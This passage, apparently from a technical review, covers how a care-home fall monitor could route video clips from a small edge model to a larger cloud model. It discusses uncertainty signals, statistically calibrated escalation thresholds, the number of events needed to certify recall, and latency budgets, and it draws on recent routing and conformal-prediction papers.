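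The remedy is to apply the two thresholds to the probability of an event itself, as *MECKD* (2025) does for fall detection with a series of increasingly large models. *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (2026) shows how much a confidence gate can gain when the first model's scores are informative. On the diagnostic task, its small model alone had an AUROC of 0.842 and its large model 0.962. Escalating 20.3% of cases gave 0.941, about four fifths of the improvement from using the large model for every case. On data unlike the training set, the AUROC was lower, at 0.806 for the small model, 0.915 for the large model and 0.892 with escalation.

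Small language models give weaker signals. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, put 8,398 multiple-choice questions to two Qwen3 models. On the held-out half, answer entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.682 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.767 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Even in the third of questions on which the smaller model was most confident, 29.5% of its answers were wrong. Rescaling its confidence using separate data brought the stated probabilities much closer to its actual accuracy, but rescaling a single score in this way does not change how the answers are ranked, so it cannot help the router find the confident errors.

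*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, whether or not the answers were right. Entropy could still be a useful signal, because AUROC depends only on order and tiny differences are enough to rank answers. Mudgal averaged over everything the model wrote, whereas Khan and T compared only the probabilities of the permitted option letters, which is closer to what a monitor with a fixed question would do.

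### Asking the model how sure it is

When a provider hides token probabilities, the router can prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, which adds only a few words to the output. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has the model return a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its choice to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate.

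Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested stated confidence on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion. Each model gave its judgment first and then the probability that it was correct. The AUROC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three stated lower confidence on decisions that had divided the human markers, so their confidence was not arbitrary. The best cascade agreed with the markers almost as well as its large model did (a kappa of 0.802 against 0.819, where 1 is perfect agreement) and cost 76% less.

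The Gemini model used only three confidence values in all 2,100 decisions, and no threshold could bring its cascade close to the large model's accuracy. A care home using such a model could not tell a 0.01% chance of a fall from a 1% chance, because both would probably receive the same number.

These three "small" models run in the provider's data centre and may be much larger than any model that fits on a care home's server. Burleigh cites an earlier benchmark of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in which trained probes and a score based on token probabilities did better than stated confidence. If an edge model exposes its token probabilities, they are a better signal to try first than its stated confidence.

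### Asking more than once

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The router draws k answers with some randomness, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Pishehvar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if a separate language model finds that each implies the other.

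In one of Mudgal's examples, a small model answered a four-option question five times and gave D, A, B, D and C. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × (0.2 × 2.32) = 1.92 bits.

The entropy would have been 0 bits if all five answers were identical and 2.32 bits if all five were different. The actual value was above the threshold of 1.343, so the router sent the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

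Mudgal reports that routing on this signal raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, but this gain may be overstated. Each result is based on only 20 to 50 questions. Some small models scored between 0% and 8% on questions with two options, far below guessing, which suggests that the grader could not parse many of their answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from the larger model following the answer format. In the worked example, Mudgal gives the token entropy of the answer "D" as 0.000 bits, yet the model produced four different letters in five attempts. A model that certain of D would almost never do this, so the two measurements probably did not describe the same distribution.

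Comparing a model's repeated answers cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. Mudgal found that Gemma 3 1B gave consistent but wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and did not trigger escalation. Likewise, an edge model that always mistakes a person under a blanket for bedding would have low semantic entropy and would not escalate.

Semantic entropy has a further weakness when the verdict is yes or no. Five sampled answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the entropy can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. If the model gives "event" a 1% probability, all five answers will be "no event" about 95% of the time, even though 1% is well inside the escalation band. For a one-word verdict, sampling gives only a rough estimate of a token probability that the router could read directly, and it takes more computation. Sampling can add information if the model describes the scene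 or reasons before it decides, because separate attempts may then lead to different verdicts.

Longer answers can make the grouping step overstate disagreement. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. The longer answers did not follow from the shorter ones, so the entropy was close to its maximum even though the samples agreed on the capital. They solved this by extracting a short final answer before grouping. A care home's monitoring system should likewise compare only the verdicts and ignore differences in how the model describes the furniture.

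The signal can also come from comparing the model's answer with the answer from one extra run. Khan and T used a copy of the model with weights stored at lower numerical precision for the extra run. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best score from this comparison had an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for entropy, which needs no extra run. Running the original model again with the options in a different order raised the AUROC to 0.732. But when they used the scores to route questions to the 1.7-billion-parameter model and counted the computation for the extra run, entropy gave the better result for the same total computation.

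### Checking the signal against difficulty and cost

The GSM8K result of 0.871 used ten samples per problem. Pishehvar and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result on synthetic arithmetic, where semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs on the same 96 problems. They then tried a baseline that scored each problem's apparent difficulty by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a simple text search can extract from the question. This baseline reached 0.839 and 0.830 without using a model. Since semantic entropy itself had varied by 0.037 between the runs, they treated differences below about 0.04 as noise. By that standard, taking ten samples per problem detected errors no better than the difficulty score did.

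The result on GSM8K held up under the same check. They estimated difficulty there by counting the calculation lines in the reference solution. This score reached only 0.649, even though it used the solution, which a working router would not have. On a second sample of 150 problems, semantic entropy reached 0.863 and the difficulty score reached 0.621.

The equivalent baseline for a monitor would use properties such as how dark the frame is, how loud the thud is or the hour of the night. If darkness predicts the edge model's misses as well as semantic entropy does, the router can escalate dark frames and skip the sampling that semantic entropy requires.

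Another check is how much a perfect router could gain over sending everything to the large model, which is the share of problems that only the small model gets right. That share was 2.1% on the synthetic problems, too little for any signal to show much benefit, and 8.8% on GSM8K. In a pilot on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, both models were wrong on 72% of items, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong. For those questions, a larger model was not a substitute for a source of facts.

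On GSM8K, routing did better than either model alone. The best result was 52.8% accuracy with 56% of problems escalated, compared with 48.4% when the large model answered every problem and 43.5% when the same number were escalated at random. The router beat the large model because it kept some correct answers that the large model would have replaced with wrong ones.

It also cost more. Suppose one run of the large model costs γ times as much as one run of the small model. The router pays for k small-model runs on every problem and for the large model on a share r, a total of k + rγ. Sending everything to the large model costs γ. Routing is therefore cheaper only if

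γ > k / (1 − r).

With ten samples from the small model and a 10% escalation rate, routing saves compute only if the large model uses more than 11.1 times as much per run as the small one. This threshold rises to 14.3 times at a 30% escalation rate and about 23 times at 56%. Judging by parameter counts, the large model in this test used about 12 times as much compute as the small one. The most accurate router therefore used the equivalent of 16.7 small-model runs per problem, compared with 12 for using the large model every time.

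Using fewer samples solved most of this problem. In a separate comparison, AUROC was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. With five samples, the router escalated 55% of problems, cost 11.6 units and reached 52.0% accuracy. Adding token probability to the signal allowed the router to escalate 40% of problems, at a cost of 9.8 units and with 50.8% accuracy.

The care home's fees and processing time are harder to express as a single ratio. Runs on its own server incur no cloud fee, but taking five samples per clip would increase the number of runs from 8,000 to 40,000 a day, and the time they take is a separate constraint. The accuracy figures apply even less well to the care home because they come from one dataset and one pair of models, and the small model was wrong on 63% of problems, whereas the care home's edge model is wrong on about 1% of clips.

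### Unfamiliar input and fixed rules

The signals described so far depend on the edge model's own answers, but a router can also use the input. An encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the router measures how close that list is to the lists for clips with known outcomes. If none is close, that is a reason to escalate even when the edge model is confident.

Pishehvar and colleagues used this kind of lookup to predict outcomes from similar past questions. The similarity score was useful for detecting a fault in two runs, where they had built the records with one encoder and searched them with another. Similarities that should have been high fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, and in the worse run the predictions were less accurate than chance. In the same way, a sudden fall in similarity across all rooms might reveal a changed camera setting or a faulty software update.

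Similarity was a weaker guide to individual errors. On GSM8K, the lookup detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.607, against 0.872 for semantic entropy on the same problems, though its running cost was only 57% of the cost of always using the large model. Its AUROC for predicting the large model's success fell from 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic to 0.518 on GSM8K, barely better than chance. Arithmetic problems that look alike are usually equally hard, which is not true of word problems. The same problem would arise in bedroom monitoring. A clip of a resident lying in shadow beside the bed may closely resemble hundreds of stored clips of an empty floor, so the router would accept the wrong verdict. Neither benchmark tested the lookup on new kinds of input.

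Fixed rules can catch a model's confident errors because they ignore its confidence. In *SuperSenseDoctor* (2026), a contactless health monitor, fixed rules decide whether sensor readings amount to an event, and a language model acts only after the rules have opened one. The rules gave the expected result in 58 of 60 hand-written cases, which included falls, abnormal breathing and conflicts between sensors. This shows that the software largely follows its specification, but not how many real falls the specification covers.

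The care home could use a rule to send clips to the cloud even when the edge model has confidently labelled them "no event". For example, it might escalate every clip with a loud thud after which the camera detects no standing person for 30 seconds. If the rule added 50 clips without an event per day, it would cost 3.5 units a day at the earlier prices. Escalating a fall that the router would otherwise have missed saves about 940 units on average, so the rule would pay for itself if it caught one such fall every nine months. Staff can easily inspect and correct a short list of rules, but a long list may send so many clips to the cloud that the router has little effect.

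### Predicting what the larger model would add

A router can instead learn to predict the benefit of escalating. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, do this for a system that flags high-stakes conversations with a chatbot. A probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the internal activity of a language model and scores every conversation. A larger model, the expert, can give a second score. They define the delegation value of a case x with true label y as

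v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

the expert's probability for the true label minus the probe's. If a clip shows a fall to which the edge model gives a 0.1% probability and the cloud model 90%, the delegation value is +0.899. If there was no fall and the two models give 0.1% and 2%, it is 0.98 − 0.999, or −0.019.

The true label is unknown when the router has to decide. Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the delegation value, using labelled conversations that both models had already scored. The router calls the expert only when the predicted value exceeds a threshold.

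Two of their cases show how escalating by uncertainty can misroute cases. In one, the text was a wrist scan report labelled low-stakes. The probe correctly gave it a high-stakes score of 0.051, but the expert wrongly gave it almost 1.00. The uncertainty rule selected the conversations whose scores were closest to the middle of the batch's ranking. This one was 24th closest of 128, so it would go to the expert when the budget allowed calls on 20% of cases. Escalation would have made the answer wrong, but the new rule kept the probe's answer because the predicted delegation value was −0.66.

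In the other case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly classified the conversation as low-stakes with high confidence. Because the conversation ranked 100th of 128 for uncertainty, the uncertainty rule accepted that answer. The delegation-value rule sent the conversation to the expert, which classified it correctly. Confident errors of this kind are the most likely to leave a resident's fall undetected.

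Across four datasets, with a budget that allowed expert calls on 35% of cases, their method beat the uncertainty rule by 0.040 in the AUROC of the final scores and by 2.8 percentage points in accuracy. The methods also combined the two scores differently, but the advantage remained when both combined them in the same way. When the expert was usually worse than the probe, the method still found cases where the expert helped, and it stopped calling the expert at about 35% of cases even when the budget allowed more.

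Bouchard's question-answering results partly support training the escalation signal on the gain from escalating to the next model. For scores computed from a numerical summary of the question and answer, this beat training on the current model's correctness on four of five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of final accuracy. On two of the five, however, a score based on token entropy, which needs no training, did better than both. A learned signal should therefore have to beat the token-entropy score before anyone commits to maintaining it.

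Pona and colleagues tested on equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so their results don't show how well the method would find events as rare as one in 4,000. The definition would also fail in the care home if used unchanged. With the two scores above, a clip with a 0.1% chance of a fall has an expected delegation value of about −0.018, because the small but likely loss outweighs the large but unlikely gain. The router would therefore keep the clip, although the cost rule would escalate it. To fix this, the builder would have to weight the gain on real events by how serious it is to miss one. Training examples are also scarce. The most useful are falls that the edge model missed and the cloud model would catch, but the home has at most about 73 of these a year, and nearly all are unlabelled.

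### Separating lack of knowledge from doubt

A single score cannot show whether a larger model or a person is more likely to settle a case, so Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) use two tests in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*. The edge model passes the knowledge test if its confidence stays stable when they vary its final layer or the wording of the prompt, and it passes the confidence test if its average confidence is high. It answers only if it passes both. If it fails the knowledge test, the question goes to the cloud, where a larger model may know more. If it passes the knowledge test but fails the confidence test, the question goes straight to a human expert, on the theory that the question is ambiguous. The cloud model takes the same two tests on the questions it receives, and if it fails either one, the question goes to the expert.

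Suppose that three versions of a prompt produce confidences of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The variance is only 0.0025, so the model's uncertainty is stable and a person should decide. Confidences of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95 have a variance of 0.11, which suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge and the case should go to the cloud model. In the care home, an unfamiliar hoist might produce high variance, while a bed blocking the view might produce low variance. Low variance would then indicate a blocked view, which the router must detect to choose abstention over escalation.

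Hou and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They wanted at most 30% of the final answers to differ from the expert's, with 95% reliability. Neither the edge model nor the cloud model met this target alone. The cascade met it at a lower cost than sending every question to the expert, provided that they chose the thresholds with a statistical test. It missed the target when they picked the lowest-cost thresholds that had met it on 100 labelled questions. Varying the model's final layer gave fewer wrong answers than varying the prompt.

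These results support the method of choosing thresholds more than the split between knowledge and doubt, because no comparison removed either of the two tests. The prices also favour human review more than the care home's do, because an expert costs 10 units against 7 for the cloud model and is always right. The version that varies the prompt calls each model ten times, so at these prices an answer from the edge model costs 15 units, more than asking the expert.

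## Setting thresholds on held-out data

Hou and colleagues' telecom cascade missed its target when its threshold was chosen without a statistical test. Some thresholds perform better on a small sample than they will on new data, and a builder who takes the threshold that escalates least while meeting the target tends to pick one of these. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also warns against choosing a threshold just because its measured error is low enough. Builders can address this by leaving a margin between the measured error and the target, and they can calculate how large it should be.

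This method also works without the true probability of an event, which the cost rule needs. The builder measures what happens at each threshold, so the edge model's score only has to be higher for most events than for most ordinary clips.

### The procedure

The builder starts by choosing which error rate to limit. For the care home, a good choice is the edge miss rate: of all the clips that show an emergency, the share that the router accepts as "no event" on the edge model's verdict. Suppose the home wants this rate to be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The steps are then:

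1. Freeze the wake gate, the edge model and its prompt, and list the candidate thresholds.
2. Collect a calibration set of labelled clips that played no part in training or tuning the model.
3. For each threshold, count how many of the events the router would accept as "no event".
4. Turn each count into an upper bound on the true miss rate.
5. Discard every threshold whose bound exceeds 5%.
6. Of the rest, use the one that costs least to run.

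Step 4 usually uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for any sample size. If the router misses k of n events, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is the true miss rate at which k or fewer misses would occur with probability δ. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which applies these bounds to clinical decisions, gives the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which a standard spreadsheet function can compute. With no misses, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n).

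Here is an illustrative result for 300 event clips:

| Accept "no event" below this score | Events missed, of 300 | Measured miss rate | Upper bound (95%) | Clips escalated per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 3,100 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1,900 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 950 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 520 |
| 0.02 | 13 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 260 |

A threshold of 0.02 fails, although its measured miss rate of 4.3% is acceptable. A router with a true miss rate of 6.8%, which is too high, would still have a measured rate of 4.3% or lower one time in twenty. The highest threshold that passes is 0.01.

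### Testing several thresholds

Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, so testing five candidates makes it more likely that at least one bad threshold passes. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by treating the choice as a set of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the builder supposes that the true miss rate exceeds the limit and calculates how likely so few misses would then be. With 8 misses in 300 and a 5% limit, that probability is at most 3.4%, low enough to reject the supposition.

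The simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among them. Each of the five thresholds would have to pass at 1%, which allows only 6 misses in 300. The home would then have to use the 0.005 threshold and escalate 950 clips a day instead of 520. It could instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from safest to riskiest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so the home keeps the 0.01 threshold.

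The order of the candidates must not depend on the data used to test them. When the best order isn't obvious, the builder can choose it using a separate portion of the labelled data. Pona and colleagues did this for their chatbot monitor, using 30% of the calibration data to choose and order the candidates and 70% to test them.

Any threshold that passes is safe to use, so the builder can use the same data to choose among them by cost. The method can also enforce two limits, such as one on missed events and one on escalations, by keeping only the settings that pass both tests. If no setting passes, the home needs a better edge model, more labelled events or a looser limit.

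### What the confidence level refers to

The confidence level accounts for random variation in the calibration set. If a hundred homes each collected 300 events and followed the procedure at 90% confidence, at most about ten would have a true miss rate above the limit. No home could tell from its calibration data whether it was one of them. The confidence level does not mean that the router is right about 90% of clips, or that a given night has a 90% chance of passing without a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran one version of Learn then Test at this setting on 1,000 random splits of an image dataset, and it exceeded its limits in 10% of them, the most the setting allows.

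Conformal risk control is a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary miss to the count and choose the least cautious threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 300 events and a limit of 5%, this allows 14 misses, so the home could use the 0.02 threshold and escalate only 260 clips a day.

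The guarantee covers only the average over all possible calibration sets. If a hundred homes set their thresholds as loosely as this rule allows, their average miss rate would be just under 5%, but about 46 of them would exceed 5%. The method's own tests show a similar spread. With a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that an image model failed to mark, the average over 1,000 trials was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. An average may be good enough for a company with hundreds of sites, but a single home that calibrates once would be better served by the stronger guarantee.

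Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. Otherwise, the true rate can be far above the limit. The edge miss rate meets this condition, because accepting fewer clips can only reduce the number of missed events. The share of errors among accepted clips may not, because errors and accepted clips both fall, so their ratio can rise. The simple rule sets only one threshold. *CARE* (2026), a safety check for medical summaries, uses it for a single setting and switches to Learn then Test where two settings vary together.

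### The error rate that hides missed events

If the builder instead limits the share of errors among accepted clips, as much of selective prediction does, a router that accepts every clip as "no event" meets a 5% limit while missing every emergency. Its error rate is only the base rate, 0.025%.

The procedure would even favour this router, because it passes without escalating any clips. A calibration set of 1,000 ordinary clips would probably contain no events, and the upper bound of 0.3% on accepted errors would look excellent. To keep the miss rate to 1%, the limit on accepted errors would have to be about one in 400,000 clips.

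Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, measured this failure on records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. Their system cleared patients it classified as low-risk and sent the rest to a person. They set one threshold for all patients, so that the system would rule out the true outcome for at most 10% of them. After they adjusted the risk scores to the group's death rate, the system met this target (9% on average) and the share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%. But it also cleared 39% of the patients who died. Most patients survived, so the survivors' scores largely determined the threshold.

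Li and colleagues also show that if the base rate is π and the overall error limit is α, the limit guarantees only that the system will not rule out the event in at least a share 1 − α/π of real events. For their patients, this share is 1 − 0.10/0.228, or 56%. In the care home, a limit of 0.025% or more does not guarantee this for any real events.

The solution is to calibrate on the events alone, as in the care home's procedure. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) limits the error rate separately among events and non-events, and its guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the mix of cases within each group stays the same. The home can therefore gather event clips from several similar homes over many months without matching the proportion of events in an ordinary day.

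Their measure is slightly stricter than the edge miss rate because it counts only the cases that the system decides itself. If the router missed 8 of 300 events and escalated 60, the edge miss rate would be 8 in 300 (2.7%), and their measure would be 8 in 240 (3.3%). This prevents a system from looking accurate merely because it rarely decides. For a router that sends its undecided clips to a capable cloud model, the edge miss rate measures silent misses at the edge more directly.

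### How many events a claim needs

To support a recall of 99% with 95% confidence, a router must handle 299 events in a row without a miss. If its true recall were 99%, it would manage this with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. Every miss raises the number required:

| Recall to support, with 95% confidence | Events needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
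| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Recall here covers only the clips that reach the router, so event recall for the whole system will be lower. Conformal risk control would need only 99 events without a miss to support a 1% limit on misses, because its guarantee is weaker.

A good router can easily fail such a test. One with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 299 events without a miss. The builder therefore needs either a router whose true recall is well above the claimed recall or many more test events than the minimum.

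At two emergencies a day, 299 events would take five months to occur. Finding them by watching random footage would mean labelling about 1.2 million clips, which at two minutes each would take one reviewer about four and a half years of round-the-clock work. In practice the builder has to start from falls that staff in this home or others already know about. This biases the sample, because the records leave out falls that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for the edge model to detect. Staged falls are easier to collect, but a bound computed from them applies only to staged falls.

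Separate claims for different groups need still more events. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* divides the allowed chance of error among all the candidate policies and patient groups it checks. With five thresholds, three types of room and the home as a whole, there would be 20 checks, each with an allowed error chance of 0.25%. Supporting a claim of 99% recall in one type of room would then require 597 events in that type of room with no misses.

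The home also needs separate events for testing the finished system. Li and colleagues split their patients into three separate sets, one to adjust the scores, one to set the thresholds and one to measure the result. With only 28 deaths in total, this left about seven for setting thresholds, but a 10% limit on missed deaths requires at least nine in that set before the system can clear anyone. When they calibrated on the deaths alone, the system therefore cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died but sent 95.6% of all patients to review.

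False-alarm rates are much easier to certify than miss rates, because uneventful data is plentiful. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used only successful runs to set the alarm threshold for a monitor that watches AI agents operating a computer, with a 10% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence. The monitor raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures. They state that the certificate covers false alarms and does not guarantee detection. Buyers of a "certified" alarm should ask which of the two error rates the certificate limits.

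### HydroReasoner's flood thresholds

Zhou and colleagues used a Clopper-Pearson bound to set the thresholds of their street-flood monitor, HydroReasoner. It grades an image as no flood, below 15 cm, 15 to 30 cm, or above 30 cm, and the two deepest grades count as high risk. The edge model grades each image three times and takes the majority verdict. The router accepts that verdict only if it passes four checks:

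- All three answers are in a readable format.
- All three chains of reasoning follow a valid path through a small graph of flood rules, such as the rule that water above half a car's wheel is deeper than 30 cm.
- All three grades agree.
- The model's probability for the final grade is at least 0.65 if the grade is low-risk, or 0.70 if it is high-risk.

They chose the two probability thresholds on 200 labelled images, as the lowest values for which the upper bound on errors among accepted images was at most 5%, at 90% confidence. They then tested the router on 200 images similar to the training data and 1,000 from street cameras in Tianjin:

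| | Similar images | Tianjin cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the edge model alone | 92.0% | 87.6% |
| Images escalated | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy on accepted images | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| Edge model's errors that the router escalated | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| High-risk images that the edge model graded low-risk | 0 | 5, all escalated |
| System-level high-risk recall | 100% | 100% |

The error limit held in Tianjin. The router accepted 23 wrong grades among 747 images, which gives an upper bound of 4.1% on the error rate at 90% confidence. The edge model confused high risk with low risk 45 times, but the router escalated all of those cases, so none were among the 23 accepted errors.

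There is much less evidence on missed floods. Zhou and colleagues define system-level high-risk recall as the share of high-risk images that the edge model grades as high-risk or the router escalates. All 500 high-risk images from Tianjin counted as recalled, which would support a recall of at least 99.4% with 95% confidence if the images were independent. But the edge model graded 495 of them as high-risk by itself, so only five images show whether the router catches the edge model's misses. It caught all five, but with so few images, the usual 95% interval for its catch rate extends down to about 48%. Supporting a catch rate of 95% would take at least 59 misses by the edge model, or about 5,900 high-risk images at the observed one miss per hundred.

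The measure also counts every escalated image as caught, although Zhou and colleagues ran no cloud model. A router that escalated everything would score 100% even if the cloud model always answered "no flood". It is also unclear which cloud model would help. On the full Tianjin set, GPT-5 graded 75.9% of images correctly and Gemini 3 graded 81.0%, both below the edge model's 87.6%. The edge model was right on only about 60% of the escalated images, so a larger model could still do better on those, but there are no separate results for larger models on those images.

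The two thresholds are the wrong way round for preventing misses. Zhou and colleagues set the stricter one for high-risk grades because they consider errors there more serious. But missed floods start with a low-risk grade, which the router accepts at a probability of only 0.65. The stricter threshold mostly sends possible false alarms for a second look. To prevent misses, the router should require a much higher probability before accepting a low-risk grade.

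Also, half of the images were high-risk. On a street that floods a few times a year, a router that always output "no flood" would meet the same 5% limit. Recall on high-risk images could be similar on such a street if its floods look like those in the test. The 25.3% escalation rate and the 96.9% accuracy would probably change, because they depend on the mix of images.

Zhou and colleagues also used the 200 calibration images to tune the model's settings and decide when to stop training, so the images were not held out. They describe no correction for trying several pairs of thresholds. They call the method conformal risk control, but a bound that covers two thresholds and holds with a stated confidence is closer to Learn then Test.

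### Routing between language models

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, compared this kind of calibration with ordinary tuning. A small classifier reads each question and sends it to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much. A violation is a question that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 would have got right. They limited the violation rate among questions sent to Mixtral, at 90% confidence. The tuned router used the lowest threshold that met the limit on a separate set of questions.

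| Benchmark | Limit | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Violation rate | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 30% | Upper bound | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 30% | Tuned | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 20% | Upper bound | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 20% | Tuned | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The margin had a large downside on GSM8K, where the classifier could barely predict which questions Mixtral would handle, and a small one on MMLU. The tuned router's failure on GSM8K is limited evidence because it comes from one split of the data, with about 670 questions. The router exceeded the limit by 1.7 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8.

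Uddin and Bauer also searched many thresholds and took the lowest that passed. This relies on the violation rate never rising as the threshold becomes stricter, and they found that it didn't rise in 99.3% of steps on GSM8K. As an alternative, they mention a stricter search that starts from the safest threshold and stops at the first failure.

A care home could not use the same target, because the violation rate is a share of accepted cases. When events are rare, it can stay low even if the system misses most of them. The rate also counts a case as safe when both models are wrong, because escalating would not have helped. That is reasonable for judging a router, but a care home also needs to count the falls that both models miss.

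### What breaks the guarantee, and how to recalibrate

All these methods assume that the calibration clips and future clips are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model must stay fixed. A deployed monitor will eventually violate these assumptions.

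A bound from one home is not guaranteed to hold in another, where different beds or camera angles may make falls harder to recognise. HydroReasoner's escalation rate rose from 15.0% to 25.3% on the Tianjin cameras, and a jump like this can reveal a change without any labels. A steady rate doesn't rule out a change, because the edge model may be wrong about the new scenes with high confidence. A new home could start by escalating every clip, then raise the threshold as it collects its own events.

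Seasons can have a similar effect. A thermal camera may record less contrast between a person and the floor in a heatwave, and a threshold set on falls recorded in winter would not allow for that. The calibration set should cover a full year if possible. Until it does, the builder should treat the first summer like a new site.

A model update, a new prompt or a compressed version of the model changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the same miss rate. These changes are the easiest to deal with if the home has kept its event clips, because the builder can rerun them and repeat the procedure without waiting for more falls. But any clips developers used to choose between versions are no longer held out. An update to the cloud model doesn't change the edge miss rate, but the builder has to measure the cloud model's misses again.

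Treating related clips as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A single fall may produce ten clips, and one resident may account for a third of all falls. If 299 clips came from only 30 separate falls, and the router always caught or missed all the clips of a fall together, a perfect result would support a recall of about 90%, not 99%. The builder should count falls instead of clips, and keep each resident's clips on the same side of any split between training and calibration data.

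Some methods try to correct for changes in the data. The method in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current data, but weighting reduces the effective number of events. Uddin and Bauer suggest adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as errors are discovered. A monitor's silent misses are rarely discovered, so this would work better for false alarms.

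Frequent recalibration also has drawbacks. With about 60 emergencies a month, one month of new data supports a recall of 95% only if the router misses none of them. Each new calibration at 95% confidence also has up to a 5% chance of choosing a bad threshold, and over twelve months the chance of choosing at least one could reach 46%. A home that plans to recalibrate monthly should either use a stricter confidence level each time or keep adding to one pool of events, removing those that no longer resemble current conditions.

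## Keeping escalation within the time available

The thresholds in the last section treat an escalated clip as safe, however long the cloud model takes to answer, but a late alert does not count towards event recall. A builder therefore has to set a time limit for escalation and decide what the router does if no answer arrives in time.

### Where the time goes

For an escalated event, the delay before the alert is

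delay = gate + k × edge + network + queue + cloud.

The gate adds to the delay the time it takes to detect the event and finish recording the clip. The edge model then runs k times, so five samples run one after another at two seconds each add ten seconds before the clip is sent. The rest of the delay comes from the network transfer, the wait for a free server and the cloud model's processing time.

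Akgul and colleagues timed each stage of CoSense-LLM in apartments with a moderate internet connection. Each cell gives the median and then the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finished, in milliseconds:

| Stage | Edge only | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the sensor data | 48 / 60 | 49 / 62 |
| Look up local notes | – | 21 / 36 |
| Choose the route | 5 / 9 | 7 / 12 |
| Model reads the prompt | 80 / 140 | 210 / 380 |
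| Model writes the answer | 160 / 240 | 420 / 690 |
| Final processing | 12 / 20 | 18 / 28 |
| Whole path | 310 / 495 | 745 / 1,220 |

Most of the extra time comes from the cloud model's reading and writing. The network added little, because a round trip took 40 ms and the system sent only short codes and text. A 5 MB video clip would take 4 seconds to send on the same uplink, and 10 seconds on the poor connection that was also tested. Timing began when a four-second window of sensor data closed, so these delays don't include the time spent collecting a clip.

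Suppliers sometimes quote the time until the first word appears, which can be far shorter than the time until the verdict. In *EdgeJury* (2026), where several small models review one another's answers, the median time was 287 ms to the first word and 8.4 seconds to the final answer. If a cloud model gives its verdict before its explanation, the handset can ring while the model is still writing, but the model loses any accuracy it would have gained by reasoning before it answered.

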